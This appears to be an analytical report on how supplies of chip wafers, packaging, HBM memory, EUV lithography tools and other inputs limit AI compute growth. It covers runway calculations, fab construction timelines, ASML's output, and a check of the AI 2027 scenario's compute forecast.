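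The number of new fabs is a weak guide to capacity growth because fabs vary widely in size. In 2025 SEMI counted 97 high-volume fabs due to open between 2023 and 2025, when capacity grew or was forecast to grow 5.5 to 6.6 percent a year. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports SEMI's count of about 89 fabs in planning or construction for 2026 to 2030. That is fewer per year, but the two counts may not cover the same types of plant.

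### The runway formula

While AI uses a small share of an input, its use can grow much faster than supply. The runway is the number of years before AI would need all of it:

years = ln(1 ÷ share) ÷ ln(AI demand growth ÷ supply growth)

Both growth terms are yearly multiples, so 15 percent growth is written as 1.15. The formula follows because AI's share of supply is multiplied each year by the ratio of these multiples, and the runway ends when the share reaches one.

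In 2025 the four designers used about 10 percent of N3 and N5 wafers. If their demand doubles every year and supply grows by 15 percent a year, demand would equal supply after ln(10) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.15), or 2.30 ÷ 0.553, which is about 4.2 years. AI's share would be 17 percent in 2026, 30 percent in 2027, 53 percent in 2028 and 91 percent in 2029. In 2030 AI companies' demand would be 1.6 times the world's supply.

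The demand term has to be in wafers, because compute grows faster than the number of wafers used to make it. In 2025 the compute that companies installed grew 2.7-fold, while the four designers' logic wafers slightly more than doubled, so each wafer provided roughly 30 percent more compute. At that rate, a scenario in which compute grows 2.6-fold a year needs wafers to double each year, as in this example. Putting 2.6 into the formula instead of 2 would understate the runway, giving 2.8 years.

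The 10 percent share also leaves out the CPUs and switches that go with accelerators. For Blackwell racks, these add about 30 percent to the number of wafers needed, which raises the share to 13 percent and cuts the runway to 3.7 years.

For N3 alone, AI demand would reach total output much sooner. Chiam and colleagues' figure of just under 60 percent for 2026 already includes CPUs and networking chips. With the same growth rates, AI would need all of N3's output after ln(1 ÷ 0.6) ÷ 0.553 = 0.9 years, in 2027. Their own forecast is slightly slower, with AI's share rising from 60 to 86 percent in a year, a factor of 1.43. At that pace, the share would reach 100 percent after 1.4 years, and AI would need more than all of N3's output in 2028.

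| AI demand growth a year | Supply growth a year | Runway from a 10% share | Runway from a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8% | 3.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 2× | 15% | 4.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 2× | 25% | 4.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 2× | 30% | 5.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 3× | 15% | 2.4 years | 0.5 years |
| 1.5× | 15% | 8.7 years | 1.9 years |

Demand growth matters far more than supply growth over these ranges. A reader who is unsure of both should spend the effort on demand.

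Deciding which wafers to count is harder. Counting only N3 wafers underestimates capacity, because designers can move to N2, as AMD is doing with the MI400. Counting wafers from all advanced nodes overestimates it, because a chip designed for N3 can't be made on spare N5 lines. For a scenario two years ahead, the single-node count is the better guide because most of the chips' designs are already fixed. By 2030 designers will have had time to switch nodes, so it is better to count all the advanced nodes together.

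AI will also never get every wafer, and replacing the 1 in the formula with a realistic ceiling shortens the runway. For DRAM, HBM takes 22 to 28 percent of wafers in 2026. If HBM's wafer use doubles every year and total DRAM wafers grow by 5 percent, HBM would use all of them in about two years. But AI servers and other devices with processors also need ordinary DRAM. With a ceiling of 50 percent, the runway is about one year.

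Once AI companies can no longer take wafers from other buyers, the number of wafers used for AI chips grows only as fast as total wafer supply. If supply grows by 15 percent a year and compute per wafer by 30 percent, the compute added each year grows by about 50 percent, down from 160 percent before. A scenario that extends today's exponential trend leaves out this slowdown.

### Did the record show what was possible?

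Past growth might show only how much capacity customers ordered, in which case factories could have grown faster. There is good evidence that this was true before 2024. SEMI attributed the slowdown in 2023 to weak demand and excess stocks. On TSMC's *TSM Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), management said that capacity planning was "always based on the long-term market demand profile". TSMC also told investors that it now works with customers at least two to three years in advance, according to a text of its remarks on SemiWiki. A company that plans this way doesn't build as fast as it can. When demand for CoWoS appeared, TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity far faster than the earlier record suggested.

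The shortage years are a better test, because customers wanted more than suppliers could make. Memory is the clearest case. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Yet SEMI (2026) forecast in June that 300 mm memory capacity would rise only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027, while spending on memory equipment would rise 29 percent and then 11 percent. The forecast includes NAND, and more complex processes hold back the wafer count, so HBM output can grow much faster than 2 percent. Still, if money could add wafer capacity quickly, spending on that scale would have added more by 2027.

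TSMC has also responded to demand by raising its capital spending. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2024, it expected to spend slightly above $30 billion that year, and 张 reports a plan of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. But in October 2026 TSMC's C.C. Wei said the gap between demand and supply was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to a Chinese-language report by 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. New plants take years to build, so what TSMC can deliver in 2027 depends mostly on decisions it made before the shortage became severe.

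The objection is therefore weak for scenarios set one to three years ahead and stronger for later ones. Nobody has yet seen the full effect of 2026's investment, or of a programme in which customers guaranteed to buy whatever TSMC built. If doubling the investment doubled the growth of advanced logic from 15 to 30 percent a year, a generous guess given SEMI's forecasts, the runway from a 10 percent share would lengthen by about a year, from 4.2 to 5.3 years. The runway for N3 would lengthen by about three months. Even a large underestimate of possible capacity growth would change the date of the bend much less than a moderate error in demand would.

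### Comparing a scenario's growth with the record

Suppose a scenario needs 100 million H100e in 2028, five times the running example, and all of it comes from Rubins. At Chiam and colleagues' figure of 6.4 Rubins per wafer, that would take 1.95 million N3 wafers. AI companies get 0.9 million in 2026, so their supply would have to grow 2.2-fold in two years, or 47 percent a year.

No large base of advanced capacity has grown that fast, but AI companies can get part of the increase by taking N3 capacity from phone makers. Raising AI's share of N3 from 60 to 86 percent would increase its supply by a factor of 1.43. N3 output would then have to grow by a factor of 1.5 over the two years, or 23 percent a year, which is just within TSMC's long-run rate. The scenario is barely feasible, and only if the new N3 fabs open on time.

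To supply 150 million H100e, N3 output would have to grow by about 50 percent a year, or by 40 percent even if AI companies got every wafer. Both rates are well above the generous 30 percent. The scenario would fail unless much of the compute came from N2 chips or Rubin yields improved. If each wafer made 12 Rubins, the middle estimate once CPUs and switches are included, N3 output would need to grow only about 10 percent a year to supply the same compute.

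## How long new fabs, packaging lines and memory plants take

A scenario that needs 100 million H100e in 2028 depends on new N3 fabs opening on time. New logic, packaging and memory plants all go through much the same stages. The company decides to build and gets its permits. Contractors put up the shell and fit out the clean room, the filtered space that holds the machines. Suppliers deliver the machines, and engineers qualify the line by showing that its output meets customers' standards. Production then climbs to full capacity. The stages take different amounts of time for each type of plant, so the latest date a company can decide to build and still be ready in time also differs.

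### Logic fabs

C.C. Wei told analysts in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. That makes three to five years from decision to full output, which is the right figure for a scenario that relies on N3 or N2 chips. In July TSMC gave five to seven years for A14, the node after N2, but that includes developing the technology.

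Wei was answering a question about would-be competitors, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. Historical data suggest that he exaggerated the building time, at least, only slightly. *No Permits No Fabs*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied fab construction between 1990 and 2020. According to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*, the roughly 635 fabs in the study took an average of 682 days, or 22 months, from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States.

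These figures leave out the time companies spend getting permits before construction starts. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) estimates that US permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, partly because Taiwan sets time limits for some approvals. It also describes the three stages of TSMC's construction work. Contractors first lay the foundations and put up the steel frame and outer walls, then install the mechanical and electrical systems, process piping and clean room, and finally connect the machines to the pipes and power.

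TSMC decided to build its first Arizona fab in 2020, held a ceremony for the arrival of machines in December 2022 and started high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024. The project took about four years, and TrendForce puts the delay at one year. TSMC used an existing process there, having already made 4 nm chips in volume in Taiwan for more than two years.

TSMC's second Arizona fab was expected to start volume production about a year and a half after its building was finished, even though TSMC had brought the schedule forward. Contractors had finished the building by January 2026, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). 张 reports that TSMC was still installing machines in October and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

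In Taiwan, TSMC has announced fabs much closer to their opening dates. In October 2026 it said it had decided to build an additional N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, compared with Wei's two to three years. TSMC probably had a site ready, and perhaps a building under way.

TSMC has done something similar in Japan. Work on its second fab there had started by January 2026, when TSMC still said the choice of technology would depend on customers' needs. Patel and colleagues had expected a 7 nm-class process. By April TSMC had chosen N3, with production planned for 2028. A company can start building a fab's shell before it knows which chips the fab will make.

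Logic wafers for chips that ship in December start production in late July, so Arizona's second fab will add almost nothing to accelerator supply in 2027, and the Japanese fab may add nothing before 2029.

### Packaging lines

If TSMC already has a suitable building, waiting for machines probably takes most of the time needed to add a packaging line. In July 2026 Chen reported that the machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive. Equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them, which raised fears of late deliveries. In October Tom's Hardware reported a wait of eight months.

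Machines ordered in mid-December 2026 would arrive between July and September 2027. If installation and qualification take another three months, which is a guess, and assembly and testing take eight weeks, the first accelerators from these machines would ship between December 2027 and February 2028. TSMC's packaging output for 2027 therefore depends almost entirely on machines it has already ordered.

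New buildings take longer. In April 2024 SK hynix announced a plant in Indiana to package memory for AI chips, with mass production to start in the second half of 2028 (TechPowerUp). In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona. New methods, such as panel-sized packaging, also add time.

### Memory plants

SK hynix's M15X, in Cheongju, South Korea, is a recent example of a memory plant built quickly. The company decided to build it in April 2024 because it needed more clean-room space for AI memory. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X to Open by End of 2025"* reported that the company told investors it could open the plant by the end of 2025 if construction started immediately.

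| Stage | Date | Months after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Board approves the plant; construction due to start | April 2024 | 0 |
| Engineers due to start preparing on site | March 2025 | 11 |
| Clean room opens and first machines arrive | October 2025 | 18 |
| HBM wafer production starts | February 2026 | 22 |
| First accelerators with this memory could ship | about October 2026 | 30 |

The approval date comes from the company's announcement on TechPowerUp. TrendForce's *SK hynix at Full Throttle for HBM Expansion* (2025) describes the plan to send engineers, Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"* (2025) covers the opening, and HotHardware's *SK Hynix Accelerates New Fab Timeline As AI Memory Demand Surges* gives the start of wafer production. The last row adds the 34 weeks between starting a memory wafer and shipping an accelerator.

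M15X took about 650 days from the start of construction to production, slightly more than CSET's average of 620 for South Korea. Construction was no faster than in the past despite strong demand and a site next to an existing fab, although modern plants are larger and more complex.

The opening also added little memory at first. TrendForce reported that SK hynix's initial target was 10,000 wafers a month, compared with 32,000 in the original plan. It also reported that by March 2025 the company was considering nearly twice the original plan. At the 970 GB of HBM3E per wafer assumed earlier, 10,000 wafers a month would provide about 0.12 billion GB a year, less than 3 percent of 2026 HBM demand. The original plan would provide 0.37 billion GB, about 9 percent.

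SK hynix's next plant, at Yongin, is a site for four fabs, each expected to be larger than M15X (Hornbeck, 2026, *SK Hynix to open cleanroom at Yongin fab two months early*). SK hynix moved up the opening of the first clean room from May 2027 to March, and then to February (Gizmochina, 2026, *SK Hynix to fast track fab openings as memory demand spikes*). Five more clean rooms will follow.

If Yongin also needs four months from opening to wafer production, its first wafers will start in June 2027 and reach accelerators around February 2028. Wallstreetcn's *SK Hynix announces a $15 billion investment plan for the new factory* (2026) puts the start of production itself in February 2027, which would bring the first accelerators forward to October 2027. Either way, Yongin can hardly affect the number of accelerators that ship in 2027. SK hynix's dates matter most because it is the largest HBM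 supplier, but Samsung and Micron could open plants on different schedules.

### Which stages companies can shorten

Converting old lines, as TSMC is doing with N5, avoids construction. The company also plans to close two old fabs, which use 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and reuse the space for leading-edge products. Memory makers can also convert old lines. While building M15X, SK hynix planned to raise output of the type of DRAM used in HBM3E to 178,000 wafers a month at its existing fabs by the end of 2025. That is more than five times the capacity originally planned for M15X.

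A chipmaker can also get a building sooner by using someone else's. In October Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build, but insisted that TSMC would have to run the plant. Since Terafab doesn't exist yet, such a deal would not add capacity in time for a scenario set in 2027.

Companies can also build shells in advance or overlap the stages. SK hynix opened M15X's clean rooms one at a time, so the first could make wafers while contractors finished the next. The second opened about two months early, according to Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly advances M15X ramp, opens second cleanroom ahead of schedule*. Building day and night would speed up the shell and the clean room, but it would not speed up machine deliveries or shorten the months a wafer spends in production.

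Higher productivity gives the fastest gains, though they are small. In January Wei said that TSMC would focus on productivity in 2026 and 2027 because new fabs would come too late. He said, for example, that using AI in TSMC's own fabs could improve productivity by 1 or 2 percent. On 1.5 million N3 wafers a year, that would add 15,000 to 30,000 wafers, enough for about 100,000 to 190,000 Rubins.

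Rushing also carries risks. Two gas-room fires at M15X in June 2026 sent 15 people to hospital and forced thousands of workers to evacuate, according to Borecraft's *Two gas-room fires in twelve days at SK Hynix's HBM fab*. There is no evidence that the faster schedule caused the fires, but a scenario that needs every plant to open on time doesn't allow for delays from accidents.

### The years already settled

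In January, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. Wei said this spending would add "almost none" to that year's output and "a little bit" to 2027's, and that TSMC was really investing for 2028 and 2029. M15X has a similar timeline, with two and a half years between the decision and the first accelerators.

As a rule of thumb, decisions made two to three years earlier largely determine logic and memory output in a given year. New packaging capacity takes about one year if a building is available and two years or more if it isn't. Plants normally take another year or two after opening to reach full output, so a plant that opens in the scenario's target year should count for only a small part of its capacity.

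The table applies the rule as of December 2026. "Settled" means that new decisions can no longer raise output much, though output can still fall short if a plant opens late.

| Year chips ship | Logic | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Settled | Almost settled: machines ordered now would add output only at the very end of the year | Settled: the last wafers start in about May |
| 2028 | Mostly settled: a fab announced now on a prepared site would start production between March and August | Open where buildings exist | Mostly settled: SK hynix could still fill Yongin faster |
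| 2029 | Partly open: TSMC can still add fabs on prepared sites if it decides in 2027 | Open | Partly open until about mid-2027 |
| 2030 | Open, but fabs on new sites need a decision by about the end of 2027 | Open | Open until about mid-2028 |

For 2028, a scenario writer can therefore assume more packaging than TSMC now plans, but should not assume many more N3 wafers or much more memory. Process nodes are decided further in advance. TSMC plans A14 for 2028 and two variants of it for 2029, and a node it began developing today would not reach volume production before about 2031.

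### If demand jumps after a breakthrough

Suppose an AI breakthrough in January 2027 makes accelerators far more valuable, and customers immediately offer to buy as many as suppliers can make. The table shows when the first extra accelerators could ship by each route if companies decide at once and every other input is available. It uses the building times above and the production times given at the start of the check.

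| Input | Route | First extra accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Take N3 wafers from phone makers | June 2027 |
| Logic | Build a fab on a prepared site | September 2028 to February 2029 |
| Logic | Build a fab from scratch | mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
| Packaging | Put new machines in an existing building | January or February 2028 |
| Memory | Move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM | late August 2027 |
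| Memory | Order more machines for a clean room already due to open | about September 2028 |
| Memory | Build another plant like M15X | about July 2029 |

The September 2028 date for memory assumes that the machines take eight months to arrive, as packaging machines do, and that production starts four months later. The August 2027 date assumes that memory makers already have enough equipment to turn the extra DRAM into HBM stacks.

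An accelerator needs logic dies, packaging and memory, so the earliest date for any one of them overstates how quickly suppliers could respond. AI companies could outbid phone makers for N3 wafers in early 2027, but TSMC would have few free packaging lines for the resulting dies until 2028. Outside firms could package some of them. AI companies will also probably be taking most N3 wafers by then, which would leave few to buy. Large increases in all three inputs would have to wait for new logic and memory capacity, in late 2028 at the earliest and more likely in 2029 or 2030.

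Suppliers might also hesitate. Wei said in July that TSMC doesn't simply add up its customers' forecasts, because their chief executives are all aggressive, and that it checks data centres' progress before it builds. TSMC was slow to raise its capital spending after the AI boom began, but it would probably react faster now. Between January and July 2026 it raised that year's investment budget by $8 billion.

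Even if advanced AI halved the time needed to build a fab from scratch, the new fab would add no accelerators in 2027 and few in 2028. TSMC could then start production between January and July 2028, and the first extra accelerators would ship between June and December of that year. To get many more accelerators in 2027, AI would have to raise the output of existing factories by far more than the 1 or 2 percent that Wei described.

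## Suppliers further up the chain

Chip factories have suppliers of their own, so a scenario can pass the check on wafers, packaging and memory and still need more machines or materials than exist. Machines limit how fast capacity can grow. Forecasts of TSMC's 2028 capacity and of HBM output both depend on new machines arriving, and the most advanced lithography machines for both come from one company, ASML. Two forecasts that are each achievable alone might therefore be impossible together. Materials and parts are needed even if capacity doesn't grow. A fully equipped packaging line still stops without substrates, and finished accelerators are of little use without the links that join them into a cluster.

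Checking every supplier would be impossible. Dylan Patel, chief executive of SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that ASML's supply chain alone includes more than ten thousand companies (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). Five questions help identify the inputs that need a full calculation.

1. How many companies make it? With a single supplier, one firm's plans set the limit.
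2. How fast would its output have to grow? For a material, multiply the number of accelerators by the amount each one uses. For a machine, compare the need with all the machines in use, because each year's production adds to those already installed.
3. How long does it take to expand output? The answer matters only in comparison with the scenario's date.
4. What could replace it? The replacement could be another supplier, an older technology or a design that uses less.
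5. How much of it does AI already use? If the share is small, AI companies can outbid other buyers for a while, and the runway formula shows for how long.

Price isn't on the list because accelerators are worth far more than most of their inputs. According to Dylan Patel, a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion, and the lithography machines needed to print its chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion, so buyers could pay several times as much for the machines. High prices quickly move supply from one buyer to another, but they raise total output only after suppliers have time to expand.

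### ASML's output and plans

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Malik writes in *The Future Of EUV* that every process node below 7 nm requires EUV. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines.

ASML has raised its plans twice since Dylan Patel made his forecast. The April figures in the table are from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and the July figures are from ASML (2026). All are for standard ("low-NA") EUV tools. The July figures for 2027 and 2028 come from applying ASML's 30 percent increases to its 2026 capacity.

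| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, April 2026 | ASML, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 48 (actual) | |
| 2026 | 70 | 60 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | | | about 110 (under study) |
| 2030 | just over 100 | | |

ASML may therefore reach Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. In October it said that even this would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Six months earlier, chief executive Christophe Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming a bottleneck "by all possible means", Sterling and Vifflin reported for Reuters.

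ASML says it can expand without new clean rooms, so its own factory space isn't the obstacle. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that tools arrive more than a year after they are ordered, and that ASML hopes to ship them sooner by shortening its tests. Dylan Patel thinks the main difficulty is ASML's suppliers. Each tool needs about 18 near-perfect mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, which he thinks has fewer than a thousand people doing this work. He also argues that suppliers expand too little because they don't believe forecasts of AI demand. ASML's new plans weaken that argument, but the shortage ASML now expects supports his view that the company started expanding late.

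### How many tools an accelerator needs

A wafer goes through an EUV tool once for each exposure, and each trip is called a pass. Dylan Patel starts from the wafers behind one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, but gives the number of passes only for N3 and for the total. The DRAM passes here come from Frederick Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (2026), which gives four or five layers per wafer for SK hynix's two latest generations, 1b and 1c.

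| Wafers | Number per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| N5 | 6,000 | at most 20 | up to 0.12 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4–5 | 0.68–0.85 million |

The total is about 2 million passes, as Patel says. He assumes a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which comes to about 591,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of Rubins a year therefore takes about 3.4 tools, which he rounds to 3.5.

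He then estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools and will have about 700 by the end of 2030. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 700 tools could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if every tool in the world were used for AI. At Chiam and colleagues' 6.4 Rubins per wafer, a gigawatt is about 350,000 Rubins, so 200 gigawatts would be 70 million Rubins a year, or 560 million H100e, which is 28 times the running example.

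The number of tools needed per million accelerators follows from the wafer counts in earlier sections, which include the accompanying CPUs and switches and the CPUs' ordinary memory. The table assumes four passes per DRAM wafer and 20 per logic wafer, though 20 is too high for the B300's N5 wafers.

| | 1 million B300s | 1 million Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 78,000 | 156,000 |
| DRAM wafers | 410,000 | 720,000 |
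| EUV passes | 3.2 million | 6.0 million |
| Tools at 75 wafers an hour | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| Tools for 20 million H100e | 43 | 25 |

Memory needs about half the passes in both cases. The result for Rubin is close to that of Patel, whose figures imply about ten tools per million, but he assumes a third fewer DRAM wafers per chip. His firm also produced the estimate of 6.4 Rubins per wafer, so the two results are only partly independent.

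The running example passes easily. It needs at most 43 tools, and chipmakers will have about 340 by the end of 2026 if they started the year with 275 and ASML delivers 65 during it. World output of about 35 million H100e in 2026 would take 45 to 75 tools, depending on the mix of chips, or roughly 15 to 25 percent of the tools in use during the year.

ASML's plans imply that the number of tools will grow about 25 percent a year through 2028. If the passes needed for AI double each year, the runway formula implies that AI would need every tool in three to four years, in 2029 or 2030. Dylan Patel expects EUV to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, which is plausible because the supply of tools would limit AI well before AI needed all of them.

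### Could EUV capacity stretch further?

The ceiling depends heavily on how fast the tools run in practice. A contributor to SemiWiki's forum pointed out that ASML rates its recent models at 165 to 220 wafers an hour, and suggested that the ceiling might be 400 to 500 gigawatts. Those ratings assume a dose (light energy per unit of area) of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The contributor wondered whether TSMC uses 60, in which case its tools might run at little more than half their rated speed, or roughly 80 to 110 wafers an hour.

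Frederick Chen infers a speed below 50 wafers an hour from an SK hynix order of about 40 EUV tools, worth nearly 12 trillion won. He assumes that 20 of them will add capacity for 100,000 wafers a month, each with five EUV layers. That requires 500,000 wafer passes a month, or 25,000 per tool, which is 43 an hour if the tools run 80 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, because SK hynix might use more of the tools elsewhere than he assumes or buy more than it needs at first.

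TSMC's output provides another rough check on EUV tool speed. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*, the company had 56 percent of the world's EUV tools in 2023. If it kept that share, it had about 140 in 2025, when it made about 3.4 million N3 and N5 wafers. Even at 20 passes per wafer, each tool would have averaged only about 60 wafers an hour while running. The true speed was probably higher, since some tools were used for other nodes or research. Still, Patel's 75 wafers an hour looks more realistic for the existing tools than ASML's ratings.

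Future tools will be faster, but Patel left this out for simplicity. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) reports that ASML has raised the power of its light source from 600 to 1,000 watts, which should increase a tool's output from about 220 wafers an hour now to about 330 by 2030. ASML also sells upgrades for tools already in factories. If every tool became 50 percent faster, Patel's ceiling would rise from 200 to 300 gigawatts. Building more tools would help less. If ASML made 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, about 750 tools would exist at the end of 2030, enough for 215 gigawatts.

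Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts already assumes that AI gets every tool, so shifting tools from phones to AI can bring AI closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of Patel's total. Memory makers compete for the same tools, and memory accounted for 51 percent of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*.

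Chipmakers can also design processes with fewer exposures. The first version of N3 had up to 25 EUV layers (AnandTech, *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*), some of which TSMC exposed twice. The later N3E removed some layers and all the double exposures. If Rubin's wafers needed 16 passes instead of 20, the total per gigawatt would fall by 11 percent. But DRAM makers are adding EUV layers. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers* describes an increase from four layers to five or more, and TrendForce reports that Samsung also plans more than five. Going from four to six on every DRAM wafer would add 17 percent, more than cancelling the saving on N3.

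ASML's newer High-NA tools can print finer patterns in a single exposure. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel was using one in volume production on some layers of its 18A process. These tools could eventually reduce the number of exposure passes, but they don't help chips designed for N3.

Companies could also make AI chips on 7 nm lines with DUV tools, as Chinese firms do. Dylan Patel accepts that this might happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects such chips to perform much worse than you would expect from their peak speeds, because data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. As evidence, he says Blackwell can run some models about 20 times as fast as the H100 generation. But both are made on N5-family processes, so that gap comes from design and networking, and a new 7 nm chip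 could include some of those improvements.

The shortage of tools now limits future capacity more than today's chip production, because TSMC has no spare clean-room space for extra tools. If made entirely of Rubins, the earlier scenario's 100 million H100e in 2028 would take about 127 tools, or 30 percent of those installed at the start of that year, and N3 wafers would run out before tools did. Producing 500 million H100e in 2030 would take about 635 of the roughly 750 tools then in existence, so it would depend on faster tools or on chips that provide much more compute per wafer than Rubin.

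### Substrates, bonders, testers and lasers

There is less evidence about the other upstream inputs, so the screen mostly shows what would make each one run short.

A package substrate consists of layers of copper wiring and insulating film built up around a stiff core. Woven glass cloth reinforces the core and keeps it flat as the package heats and cools. Malik lists the insulating film, made by the Japanese MSG producer Ajinomoto, among the new bottlenecks in the AI build-out. The amount of film and cloth needed grows with the substrate's area and number of layers, so a forecast based on the number of packages will understate demand as packages get larger. Switching from CoWoS to Intel's EMIB doesn't avoid the problem, because EMIB packages need substrates too.

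Bonding machines stack the memory dies in HBM. The running example's 71 million stacks contain about 850 million memory dies, not counting base dies. Assuming a machine takes ten seconds to place each die and runs 80 percent of the time, stacking them in a year would take about 340 machines. Rubins would need only about 110 for the same compute. Moving from twelve dies per stack to sixteen adds a third to the bonding work per stack. Samsung and Micron would also need more machine time per stack than SK hynix, because they bond one layer at a time. Bonding machines would be a greater concern for a scenario that relies on converting ordinary DRAM lines, because ordinary DRAM doesn't need these stacks.

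Demand for testers depends on the number of packages multiplied by the time each spends in the machine. KYEC heats each Blackwell for several hours. If each package took four hours, the 8.9 million started in the running example would take about 36 million hours, enough to fill 5,000 test positions running 80 percent of the time. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the electrical testers for advanced chips. If testers ran short, chipmakers could shorten the tests, at the risk of shipping more faulty chips.

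Optical links use lasers to carry data between racks. Each Rubin has 1.6 terabits per second of network capacity for these links, according to Chiam and colleagues. Connecting 2.5 million Rubins to their first layer of switches would take the equivalent of 5 million optical modules at that speed, one at each end of every link, and large clusters need more layers of switches. Shorter links can use copper, so designers need fewer lasers if they keep more traffic inside a rack.

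Broadcom's shortage of optical components and circuit boards is the clearest recent case in which parts other than silicon and memory could hold back finished AI chips. Packaging and memory shortages have also delayed accelerators, while AI companies eased the N3 shortage by outbidding phone makers. Dwarkesh Patel gives electricity as an example of substitution. When data centres could not get enough power from the grid, their owners installed gas turbines on site. EUV delayed chips early in the decade. ASML could meet only part of the demand at that time, according to van Gerven (2026) in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*.

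The table gives the results of the screen. An input marked "unclear" is still an open question, so readers whose scenarios depend on it should look for data on suppliers' order books and delivery times.

| | EUV tools | Substrates, film and glass cloth | HBM bonders | Testers | Lasers for optical links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One | One main supplier of film | A few | Two main ones | Several |
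| Need grows with | Wafers × EUV layers | Package area and layers | Dies stacked | Packages × test time | Links between racks |
| Time to expand | Over a year from order to delivery | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Substitutes | Partial: fewer layers, High-NA, DUV | Few in the short run | Other joining methods | Shorter tests | Copper over short distances |
| AI's share of use | About 15–25% in 2026 | Unclear | Nearly all | Unclear | Unclear |
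| Shortage in 2026 | Yes, for 2027–2028 deliveries | Reported for film and circuit boards | Unclear | Unclear | Reported by Broadcom |
| Check it when the scenario | Runs to 2029 or later | Uses much larger packages or EMIB | Uses taller stacks or converts DRAM lines | Uses chips that take longer to test | Needs very large clusters |

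## Checking the AI 2027 compute forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027, and Dean's supplement estimates how many chips they would have. Enough time has passed to compare the first years of his forecast with events.

### What Dean forecast

Dean expected the world's stock of compute to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. He gets that rate by multiplying a 1.35-times yearly increase in compute per unit of silicon by a 1.65-times yearly increase in silicon made for the chips. He defines the H100e by TPP and leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as the H100.

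| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Silicon produced, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Output in H100e | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock in H100e at year end | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Power for the whole stock | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

An H100-sized chip is a unit of area here, so a Blackwell package counts as two.

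Dean took the growth rate of 1.35 times a year from Epoch AI's historical trend. He compared it with his guess that Rubin would have six times the H100's speed on 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain in speed per unit of silicon over three years, the same as the trend. For 2027 he raised the average from 2.2 times the H100 to 2.4, because he expected AI companies to use AI to design specialised chips.

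Dean reached the rate of 1.65 by looking at packaging and HBM separately. Production of both had grown about 2.5-fold in 2024. TSMC had announced 1.6-fold growth a year in packaging, and SK hynix was projecting similar growth in demand for its memory. Dean expected both inputs to double every year, faster than the companies' figures. He then divided by 1.2, which gives about 1.65, because he expected packaging yields to fall as designs became more complex and memory makers to struggle with taller stacks.

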